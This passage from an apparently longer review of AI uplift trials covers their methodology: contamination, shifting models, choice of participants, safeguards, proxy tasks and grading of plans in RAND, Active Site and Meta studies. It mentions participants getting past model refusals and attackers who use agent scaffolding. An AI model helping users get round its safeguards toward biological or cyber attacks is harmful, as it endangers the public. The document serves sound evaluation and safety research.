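Researchers use three kinds of validity to describe what can go wrong with a trial. Internal validity means that AI access caused the difference between the groups. External validity means that the result also holds for other people, settings and times. Construct validity means that the parts of the study represent what the researchers want to learn about. For example, the control group should have the resources attackers would otherwise use. A trial can have one kind of validity without the others. Active Site's trial could have measured AI's effect on pipetting perfectly and still shown little about whether AI helps people make a virus.

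Paskov and colleagues used these categories to organise what practitioners told them in July and August 2025. They found candidates through published studies and then through interviewees' recommendations, contacted 53 people and interviewed 16, for between 30 and 70 minutes each. Two researchers separately coded every transcript for recurring themes. The team then rated how far each problem comes from the nature of language models:

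| Problem | Validity at risk | How specific to language models |
|---|---|---|
| AI models changing during a study | Construct, internal | Specific to them |
| Choosing a control condition | Construct | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Differences in participants' skill with AI | Internal, external | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Contamination and spillover | Internal | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short |
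| Participants' expectations | Internal, external | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Measuring only some routes to harm | Construct | Familiar, but more frequent or severe |
| Recruiting the right people | External | Familiar, but more frequent or severe |
| Secrecy and poor documentation | External | Familiar, but more frequent or severe |
| Applying results to other models and times | External | Familiar, but more frequent or severe |

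The ratings are the research team's own judgement. Two members rated each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. Nobody asked the practitioners to rank the problems, so the table is a guide to where methods from medicine and economics will need adapting and doesn't show which problems have done the most damage.

The sample has obvious gaps. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions, only one worked for an AI company, and ten had worked on just one uplift study. Some members of the research team had also worked on Active Site's trial. Still, very few people have run such studies, and interviews can reveal problems that published papers omit. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed will probably never be public.

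### Contamination and spillover

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use the AI that the study denies them. It threatens internal validity and usually makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose 20% of people can do a task without AI and 40% can do it with AI. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits fully, 25% of the whole group will succeed, and the measured gain will be 15 points instead of 20.

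Participants in the control group of an AI uplift trial can open a chatbot in seconds, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial, as one practitioner pointed out, probably couldn't get the drug even if they wanted it. The risk is greatest when participants work online at home. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites research in which participants report routinely using language models on study tasks, and describes a survey on the recruitment platform Prolific that received an alarming number of answers apparently written by bots. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) draws on answers from 3,242 people on Prolific and from nine AI agents, each of which completed the same survey 40 times without human help. In the worst case, an uplift trial with an online control group could end up comparing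 AI answers with other AI answers.

The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, also recommends monitoring devices and reporting the steps taken to prevent contamination. Active Site blocked AI on its own devices and network, and asked about cheating in an exit survey. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But participants may not admit everything, and only five people in that group succeeded, so even one or two undetected AI users among those five would matter.

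Strict rules for participants make a study less realistic. Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying the tasks at home, messaging anyone or posting questions online, all of which a real beginner could do. The rules applied to both groups, but they probably disadvantaged the internet group more, because the AI group could still ask the AI questions. Such rules can therefore inflate the measured uplift by removing human help that people could otherwise use instead of AI. Bonuses for good results imitate an attacker's motivation, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

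Removing people who cheated from the control group is risky because they may be its most determined members, or the most stuck, and without them the two groups are no longer alike. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, whatever they did. Researchers can then separately estimate the effect on people who followed the rules. In the invented example above, they would divide the 15-point gap by the 75-point difference in AI use between the groups to recover the true 20-point effect. This works only if they know how many people cheated.

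Spillover is less deliberate. For example, someone with AI learns a useful method and mentions it over lunch, and a person in the control group tries it. This also threatens internal validity and tends to shrink the measured uplift. Active Site put its two groups in separate rooms. Other ways to limit spillover are to schedule the groups at different times, recruit people who don't know each other, or assign whole classes or teams to one condition.

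Assigning whole teams lets people collaborate naturally, but it requires many more participants. If 160 students come from eight classes, and everyone in a class shares ideas, the study has closer to eight independent results than 160. Keeping people apart requires fewer participants, but the trial then measures only what people can do alone, and some attackers work in groups.

### Models that change during the study

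Developers often update a model without changing its name, or adjust the filters and tools around it. One practitioner described a model that began refusing more requests while his team was designing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. An update could also come during a three-month trial without the researchers noticing.

If a model changes during a trial and only some participants in the AI group get the new version, they no longer all receive the same treatment, which threatens internal validity. If everyone in the AI group gets it at once, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing set of models instead of one model. That weakens construct validity for anyone who wants to know about a specific model.

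Active Site's trial is of the second kind, since the whole AI group received each new model on the same day. Its result reflects access to the leading models of summer 2025, so we can't use it to separate the effect of GPT-5 from that of o3. Comparing participants who switched to a new model with those who kept using an older one wouldn't solve this, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

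Researchers can avoid this problem by using one model version for the whole study. They usually need the developer's help to do so, and Paskov and colleagues suggest guaranteed access to stable versions with clear identifiers. But a real attacker would switch to a better model as soon as one came out. By the end of a long trial, the fixed model may be well behind what attackers use, which makes the results less relevant, however precise they are. Shorter trials reduce this gap, but they miss the slow learning that long trials are meant to measure.

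### Dropout

When people leave a study early, the groups can become different again. If struggling participants in the control group quit while those with AI keep going, the remaining control group will be unusually able, and the AI will look less useful than it is. Such uneven dropout threatens internal validity. Even when equal numbers leave each group, the people who stay may be more patient than most, which limits external validity.

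In Active Site's trial, 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as unsuccessful in the main analysis unless they had already completed the task, as two people in each group had in cell culture. The numbers are so similar that dropout probably didn't distort the main comparison much, but AI's advantage in cell culture became statistically significant in the comparison of regular attenders only. Leaving out about a dozen people per group, most of whom had failed, raises both success rates and widens the gap between them, even though it removes the same number of successes from each group.

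Paying participants keeps them in a study. Active Site paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. This again makes the study less realistic, because nobody pays a would-be attacker to keep showing up after a month of failed experiments. A trial with paid attendance is a better test of what persistent people can do than of how many people would persist. If AI mainly helps by keeping discouraged beginners going, paying everyone to stay would hide some of its effect.

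### Expectations

In a drug trial, the control group can take a dummy pill, so nobody knows who has the real treatment. There is no convincing dummy version of a capable chatbot for people who are supposed to have no AI, so participants know which group they are in and may behave differently because of it. Those with AI might try harder because they expect to succeed, or put in less effort because they expect the model to do the work. Those without it might give up, or work harder to show they can manage without it. Researchers therefore can't assume that expectations always bias measured uplift in the same direction.

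Active Site's blind assessment of samples prevented biased grading but did not address the participants' expectations. The two groups' opinions of the models diverged during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging how long people actively work, which would at least show whether one group was making more effort.

Some differences between groups are easier to remove. The same guidelines suggest giving the control group an identical screen with the AI features switched off, so that the AI group doesn't also benefit from better software. This would make the study somewhat less realistic, because people without AI wouldn't normally work in a disabled chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if only the AI group is trained to use AI, the training may also teach its members some chemistry or biology. Active Site avoided this by training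 all participants before assigning them to groups, with exercises that didn't use examples from the study.

Whether researchers should remove the effect of expectations depends on what they want to know. Expectations can distort the results if the aim is to isolate a model's ability. But they are also part of AI's real effect on misuse, because someone who believes that AI makes an attack possible may attempt one they would never have considered otherwise. A trial can't measure this effect if researchers tell every participant to attempt the task.

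Researchers can hide the treatment from participants if they compare a new model with an older one, because both groups have a chatbot and needn't know which. Some people may guess from the quality of the answers, but the groups' expectations should differ much less than if one group had no chatbot. But the trial would measure only how much more the new model helps than the old one, with all the risks of a rising baseline.

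## Choosing participants to stand in for attackers

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar to each other, but it doesn't make them similar to attackers. Researchers can't recruit people who are planning an attack, so they use students, professionals or specialists. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who warned that these substitutes differ systematically from real adversaries in their motives, incentives and constraints. Convenience also affects who takes part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory whose novices were laboratory employees. One practitioner who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

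### What a substitute has to match

A poor match can affect how many people succeed, how much AI helps them, or both. Participants who don't care about the task may fail with or without AI, which lowers both groups' scores but could make the gap between them larger or smaller. These are the likely effects on the gap when participants differ from a serious attacker in the usual ways:

| Characteristic | Usual difference from a serious attacker | Probable effect on measured uplift |
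|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | Participants know less | Unknown: they have more to learn from AI but are worse at judging its answers |
| AI skill | They have less practice and simpler tools | Too low |
| Motivation | They work for pay | Unknown, but too low if AI mainly keeps discouraged people going |
| Time | They have hours or weeks | Too low if nobody can finish in time, too high if people without AI would later catch up |
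| Money | They can't buy more computing power or outside help | Probably too low for AI agents, otherwise unknown |
| Teamwork | They work alone | Unknown: colleagues could replace the AI's advice or make better use of it |

These directions are judgements, because trials rarely vary one characteristic while holding the others constant. They can also easily reverse. For example, a short trial can overstate or understate the uplift people would get with more time. Suppose 30% of people with AI and 10% of people without it finish a task within eight hours, but 45% and 40% finish within a week. The uplift is 20 points in the short trial and 5 in the long one. On a harder task, nobody might finish within eight hours, while 20% of people with AI and 5% of people without it finish within a month. The short trial would then show no uplift.

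### Meta's 2024 study

Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty about skill by testing people of different skill levels. Meta did this with Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 employee volunteers, 31 experts and 31 non-experts, used the model as a chatbot assistant in "capture the flag" challenges, in which people break into practice systems. The model didn't significantly raise completion rates compared with search engines, and non-experts benefited only marginally.

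Wan and colleagues caution that success varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only large effects. The non-experts also worked at a technology company, so they probably knew more about computers than most beginners and may have needed less of the basic help that a chatbot can give.

### RAND's trial with two levels of skill

RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute had two and a half times as many participants and used much better models. Aguirre and colleagues wanted to know which attackers below expert level benefit from AI. Industry reports had already documented real cases of misuse, but it was still largely unknown how the growing risk was spread across attackers of different skill.

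Only half of the 157 participants had access to AI chatbots. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the challenges. The researchers analysed novices separately from technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

The challenges dealt with network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each consisting of a series of questions that led through a complete simulated operation. A participant could therefore make progress without finishing. The main results were:

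| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on completing the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, relative to finishers without it | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The completion estimates were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. If each skill level had 39 people with AI and 39 without, and about 30% finished the chain, the 95% margin of error on the gap between those with and without AI would be roughly 20 points either way, so even an 18-point gap may not be convincing. The 13-point difference between the two skill levels' gaps would have a margin of about 29 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe their evidence that novices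 gain more as limited.

Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it includes only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they would have been slower than the able novices who could finish without it, so the comparison would understate how much AI speeds up any one person. With few finishers, one or two unusually fast people could also have produced much of the difference.

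The harder chains gave almost no information about who benefits most, and they would no longer stop an attacker who had the AI agents from the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues.

### Getting started and meeting refusals

Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. They recommend that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies' security teams prepare for attackers who persist longer.

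The trial can't show whether such early help would also lead more people to attempt an attack, because its participants had already agreed to try. But if people get stuck after the first questions, early help alone won't produce many successful attacks.

The participants also had to deal with the models' safeguards. Half of those with AI access encountered refusals, and about one in five of the whole AI group, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial can't show how many more would have finished without refusals, because it had no group using models without safeguards.

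### Whether AI helps weaker or stronger users more

The pattern in the RAND trial resembles the "skill-levelling" that other studies have found, in which AI helps the least skilled people most. *Script Kiddie Uplift* adds some evidence that beginners gain. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking scenarios, and those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. The study had no expert participants, so it can't show whether experts would have gained less.

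NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, produced the opposite pattern. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that teams using AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams. Among elite teams, the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less skilled teams had weaker results with AI.

But teams chose whether to use AI rather than being assigned at random. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 1,337 human-only teams and 156 teams with AI agents registered. The analysis covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Strong teams that entered with AI may have spent months preparing their tools, and some weak teams may have entered hoping an agent would make up for their inexperience. Either would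 exaggerate the benefit of expertise.

The two patterns may also reflect different uses of AI. A chatbot can explain basics that an expert already knows, so a novice gains more from it. An agent does the work itself, and if a problem is slightly too hard for it, an expert can notice when it goes wrong and redirect it. If the agent can solve the whole problem, as in RAND's follow-up, neither kind of user has to add much. Whether a trial finds that novices or experts gain more may therefore depend on how difficult its tasks are for the model.

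### The dispute over testing novices or experts

The main argument for testing novices is their number. Suppose a country has 100 million adults with no relevant training and 200,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group would attempt a mass-casualty attack. There would then be, on average, 100 novice attackers and 0.2 expert attackers. Novices also start with little of the necessary skill, so AI could in principle change their abilities far more than it changes experts'.

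But experts are much more likely to succeed. If a novice attacker in this example had a 1 in 10,000 chance and an expert a 1 in 10 chance, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.01 from novices and 0.02 from experts. AI that doubled everyone's chances would add 0.01 successful attacks by novices and 0.02 by experts. If AI instead raised only the novices' chances tenfold, it would add 0.09, more than four times as many as doubling the experts' chances. Which group adds more danger depends on figures that nobody knows, including how likely experts are to want to do harm compared with other people.

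Two past attacks give some reason to worry about trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases are too few to establish a rate, and they come from a time when attackers had no AI to replace missing expertise.

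People who want more expert trials also argue that trials with experts would reveal the danger earlier. Experts know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. A model might give them that help long before it could guide a novice through the whole project. If a developer waits for novices to succeed in a trial, the model may already have been helping experts for some time. This argument is persuasive for projects with many difficult steps, but weaker when a model can do most of the work itself, because novices and experts might then become dangerous at about the same time.

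Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to divide AI tools in a similar way. The researchers expected language models to "raise the floor" by giving novices access to knowledge, and specialised biological models to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. Coding agents blur this division because they could help people modify or build the specialised tools, and a trial that gives novices only a chatbot would not measure that help.

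### Why expert trials are difficult

Researchers who mostly test novices have practical reasons. Paskov and colleagues heard that people with narrow specialist knowledge are hard or expensive to recruit. Experts also differ from one another more than beginners do. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of laboratory work and a professor with 20 may both count as experts but need help with different things. If the standard deviation of scores is twice as large among experts, a trial needs four times as many participants to measure an effect as precisely.

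Experts are also harder to score. Beginners can be scored on whether their cells grow, but experts may do so well on such a task without AI that there is little room for AI to help. A task hard enough to challenge experts may have no agreed answer, and few other people may be qualified to judge the result. Such a task may also be closer to the dangerous work the trial is supposed to avoid.

A crossover trial can solve part of the recruitment problem. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them use AI first. Because the researchers compare each expert with themselves, differences between experts matter much less. The number of people needed, relative to a trial with two separate groups, is approximately

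N(crossover) ÷ N(separate groups) = (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. If ρ is 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts is about as precise as an ordinary trial with 100.

The formula assumes that the two tasks are equally hard and that doing the first doesn't affect the second. An expert who learns a useful method from the AI can still use it when later working without AI, so the measured uplift may be too small for those who used AI first. Crossover trials are therefore better suited to short, separate problems than to a project lasting months.

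Anthropic has run planning trials with PhD-level biologists, so expert trials are possible, at least for planning. For laboratory work, a sensible next step would be to test people between novices and experts, such as biology graduates with some bench experience. They are easier to recruit than leading virologists and may need help with only a few steps.

### Skill with AI and future users

Domain experts can be beginners at using AI. The practitioner from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed with the same model after six months of learning to use it. In a small trial, most of the skilled AI users could end up in one group by chance. Researchers can prevent this by sorting participants by their experience with AI and randomising within each level.

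Researchers also have to decide how skilled at using AI the participants should be. One practitioner complained that studies often confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they could use the same model after several more years of practice. Researchers can measure the first with ordinary participants who get little training. For the second, they need people who are already very good with AI, or enough training time to see whether the results are still improving.

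The second question is especially important for open-weight models because developers can't recall them if users become more dangerous. A trial with untrained users could therefore support a cautious release of a hosted product but give far too little assurance for releasing the weights.

Tools matter as well as practice. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that technical sophistication was a poor guide to risk. It expects the main difference between attackers to be their "scaffolding", the code and tools that let a model carry out several stages of an attack without supervision. One espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and the most careful attackers may behave differently. But the finding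 suggests that a trial could underestimate attackers if it gives participants only a chat window, even if those participants have the right hacking skills.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying training, scaffolding, the computing power a model uses for each answer, specialisation through further training, and the chance to learn from repeated use. Testing two levels of each would give 32 combinations, far too many for one human trial. Researchers could first test the combinations that need no participants and then recruit people for the few that look most dangerous.

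### Trials with safeguards on or off

Safeguards and AI skill together determine what a trial measures:

| | Ordinary users | People highly skilled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | What the released product gives most people now | What determined specialists can get from the released product |
| Safeguards off | What the model could give most people if its protections failed | Close to the most that people could achieve with the model |

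RAND's trial belongs in the top left, although its technical participants may have been better than average with AI. Active Site's trial belongs in the bottom left, because its beginners had four hours of training and used models without safety classifiers. Neither result is a good estimate for the bottom right.

If a trial with safeguards on finds no uplift, either the model couldn't help or it refused to. A third group using the model without safeguards would show which. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 15% with the public product and 35% with safeguards off. The model could raise success by 25 points, and the safeguards prevent 20 of them. Outside researchers usually need the developer's cooperation to run this comparison, and the extra group makes the trial larger.

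A trial can make safeguards look stronger than they are, because a participant working for an hourly wage may give up after one refusal, whereas an attacker may keep trying for days or switch to another model. Even so, safeguards gave most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues little trouble. A trial can also understate the benefit of monitoring, because participants don't have to worry that a suspicious conversation will lead the developer to ban them or contact the police.

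### Specifying the attacker in advance

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by deciding exactly whom the participants represent before they recruit anyone. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing each imagined attacker by six attributes. Five of them have five tiers, and infrastructure has four. Two worked examples show how attackers who might both pass for "moderately capable" can differ:

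| Attribute | Range of tiers | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill | From using existing services to inventing new capabilities | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Domain knowledge | From none to mastery | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Organisation | From one person or a small cluster to a large institution | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Infrastructure | From public resources to large specialised facilities | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
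| Money | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | From under a day to over six months | One to six months | One day to a week |

To stand in for the lone researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting people with PhDs or postdoctoral experience and, because they already have much of the knowledge, testing whether AI helps them plan. For the criminal group, a trial should run over several sessions and test whether AI fills gaps in knowledge about the target. A one-afternoon study of second-year undergraduates would be a poor substitute for either trial.

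The profiles also make mismatches in existing trials easier to see. RAND's participants had eight hours, which puts them in the lowest time tier. In the American terrorism cases Zhang cites that have usable dates, only about 5% of attackers planned for less than a day. Hackers may work faster, but half of the intruders that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 had been inside a victim's systems for at least two weeks before anyone detected them.

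Small budgets are more realistic. Of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But a small budget for running the model can lead evaluators to underestimate what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can produce more text while working.

The proposal suggests giving less experienced participants the knowledge that the imagined attacker already has, so that they don't fail at steps where a real attacker wouldn't need AI. This could make expert trials easier. It would work for facts and simple procedures, but less well for an expert's ability to notice that a result looks wrong, which researchers can't teach in a briefing.

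Developers' policies are often too vague to guide recruitment. Zhang reviewed the safety policies that 12 companies had published as of April 2026. Magic, which develops coding models, was unusually specific about the attacker in one cyber threat, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the attackers they have in mind at all. Two companies could therefore both report that their models don't help "novices" even though one tested people who had never written a program and the other tested engineering graduates.

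The tiers need clearer definitions too. The radicalised researcher's profile describes someone with little AI experience beyond consumer services, which fits tier 1, but assigns them to tier 2, which is for people who can run their own model. Another evaluator could easily put the same person in tier 1 and recruit different participants. Zhang also proposes outside audits and a public register of profiles, which would at least expose such disagreements before the results come out.

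The six attributes don't include motivation, even though the researcher's description mentions ideological commitment. The time tier covers part of it, because an attacker who continues for months must be fairly determined. But the profile doesn't specify how the attacker responds to a refusal or a failed experiment. Researchers could add this by stating in advance how long participants must keep trying and what bonus they will receive for succeeding.

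## Safe substitute tasks and the scoring of success

Participants in a trial cannot carry out a real attack, so researchers give them proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that need some of the same knowledge or skill. They do this for legal reasons as well as for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish what they find, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often measure how much AI helps with similar but harmless work, such as making pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria.

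In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, practitioners said that it's difficult to build a good proxy and also difficult to tell how good it is.

### What each kind of proxy leaves out

| Proxy | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Knowledge of facts and methods | Working out what to ask, turning answers into a plan, and all practical work |
| Written plans | Research, planning and the choice of approach | Getting materials, doing the work, and recovering when something fails |
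| Simulated networks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems | Choosing a real target and, in many trials, avoiding live defenders |
| Harmless laboratory work | Practical skill and troubleshooting | Getting supplies discreetly, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together, and using the product |

Exam questions can test a wide range of knowledge with few resources. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of 300 multiple-choice questions. Experts identified the laboratory procedures involved in obtaining, producing and processing dangerous biological agents, and the test uses less harmful agents with similar properties in their place. Because the test is multiple-choice, a model can score points by recognising an answer it couldn't have produced by itself.

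Written plans are the cheapest way to study an attack from start to finish, and they let participants choose their own approach. But many of the practitioners interviewed for STREAM found them "highly dubious" as proxies. Reflection, which develops the model Beam, ran a small trial in which novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write plans for reconstructing a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether they would work.

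Simulated networks probably resemble real misuse most closely, because many of the same commands would work on a real computer. Laboratory proxies resemble it less, partly for safety reasons. Active Site deliberately kept its tasks unconnected. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, produced a harmless virus from DNA that the staff supplied, and measured RNA that had nothing to do with the virus. This made the trial safer, but it also meant that nobody had to combine the results into one working product.

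Practitioners described two further trade-offs to the STREAM team. Researchers can study a whole route to harm superficially or one step in depth. They can let participants choose their methods, but a laboratory can rarely afford the equipment for every method that might work.

### One route to harm among several

When a trial finds no uplift, the result applies only to the route it tested. Suppose a beginner could try three routes to the same harm, with a 3% chance of success on the first and 1% on each of the others. AI makes no difference to the first two but raises the third to 12%. A trial of the first route would find no uplift, and the average gain over all three would be less than 4 percentage points. But an attacker who picked the best route would go from a 3% chance of success to 12%. The attacker would have to know which route had become easier, but AI might help with that too.

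The results of any study with a single scenario may not apply to other scenarios. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) says there is little reason to think that the one scenario in OpenAI's 2024 study represents all biological threats. This also limits positive results, since uplift on one route doesn't show that AI helps with the others.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends separate measurements of information search, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. It also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. A doubling of exam marks is a very different finding from a doubling of successful experiments, though both give an uplift ratio of 2.

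### RAND's scored attack plans

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is an early and unusually well-documented example of scoring written plans. In the study, 45 researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific formed 15 teams of three and played the part of attackers. The four scenarios featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company.

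Twelve teams made up the main comparison. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and language model A, and one had the internet and language model B. Both models dated from the summer of 2023 and had their safeguards on. Teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. The researchers aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models.

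Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility, B, and the security experts judged operational feasibility, O. Mouton and colleagues combined the two into a viability score:

V = √(B × O)

This geometric mean penalises a plan that is weak on one side. A plan with 3 for both gets a viability score of 3.0, while a plan with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. That makes sense for an attack, which needs both parts to work. The 12 teams scored as follows:

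| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference far from statistically significant (P = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 could not usefully help with planning a biological attack. Walsh objects to RAND's broader public statement that language models don't increase the risk of a biological attack, because the study tested only planning.

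The study was too small to settle even the question about planning. Mouton and colleagues estimate that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting the observed gap of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. A single unusual team could also shift the result. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise and received the lowest score of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the teams with a model would have trailed by 0.56 points instead of 0.22.

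Safeguards probably also affected the result. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. Model B refused less often, but its users spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The study therefore measured how much two public products, with their safeguards in place, helped users in 2023.

Three extra teams worked on scenario 3 with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third was skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attribute this score to diligent reading of the academic literature, because they found from the chat logs that the team's skill at getting past safeguards had made no difference. They conclude that a team's make-up probably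 mattered more than access to a model.

The top score may be too high. The third team finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they didn't hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the plan at about 4.7, below the 5.11 that the model A team earned in scenario 2. That team outsourced some of the hardest biology, which a trial of laboratory skills would not have allowed.

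### Graders who agree and graders who are right

RAND's graders used the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert opinions. Each expert first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the expert who had given a plan the lowest score explained why, then the expert who had given it the highest score did the same, and the others added anything new. Everyone then scored the plan again. Discussion can catch a flaw that only one person noticed, but people may also defer to a confident colleague, so agreement afterwards is weaker evidence than agreement beforehand.

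Mouton and colleagues say that the graders mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly. But scores fell by over half a point on average, which is more than twice the measured difference between teams with and without a model. The discussion covered all 12 main plans, so it shouldn't have favoured either side, but the drop shows how much scores depend on how experts arrive at them. Four of the eight graders came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, which had supplied the team members, so some of the agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

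STREAM asks evaluators to report how well graders agree. A simple percentage can be misleading when most plans fail. Suppose two graders each pass 10% of the plans. If they marked at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, mostly by both failing a plan. If they actually agree on 90%, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

So the graders agree on 90% of plans, but this is less than half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The plans that matter most are the ones a grader passes, and the other grader passes only half of those.

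Language models can grade far more plans than experts can. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested one as a grader of step-by-step laboratory instructions. They say that establishing its accuracy will take a more rigorous study, and that it's hard to write a marking scheme that handles the order of steps properly. Human and model graders may also give a plan a higher mark because AI has made it clearer and more confident, even if it is no more correct.

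Even consistent grading can fail to show whether a plan would work. The marking scheme in the Beam trial listed 14 elements that a plan should contain to succeed in a laboratory. Suppose people without AI include 7 of them on average and people with AI include 12. The average score is 71% higher with AI, but if all 14 elements are essential, a plan with 12 would still fail. Adding the last element to a plan with 13 raises its score by only 8% but could make it work.

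Strict scoring has the opposite fault. According to Walsh, participants in OpenAI's 2024 study who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Someone who made one mistake that an attacker might fix in an afternoon could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Researchers could avoid both faults by reporting how much of a plan is correct, how many fatal errors it contains, and how hard each error would be to notice and repair. RAND's team also wanted finer categories, because two plans can both score 4 for very different reasons.

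Participants' opinions of the model can't replace grading. In RAND's first scenario, the team using model B said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored the lowest of all 12.

Scoring laboratory results takes less judgment, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. After Active Site's trial ended, the team cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original target, because the small quantities of DNA it had supplied made that target unrealistic. The team did this before learning which participants had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen the new target to favour either group. The success rates for virus production still depend on that choice. Shared equipment can also affect results. Practitioners told the STREAM team that if one participant contaminates a workstation, the next person's experiment may fail.

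### A formula for choosing proxies

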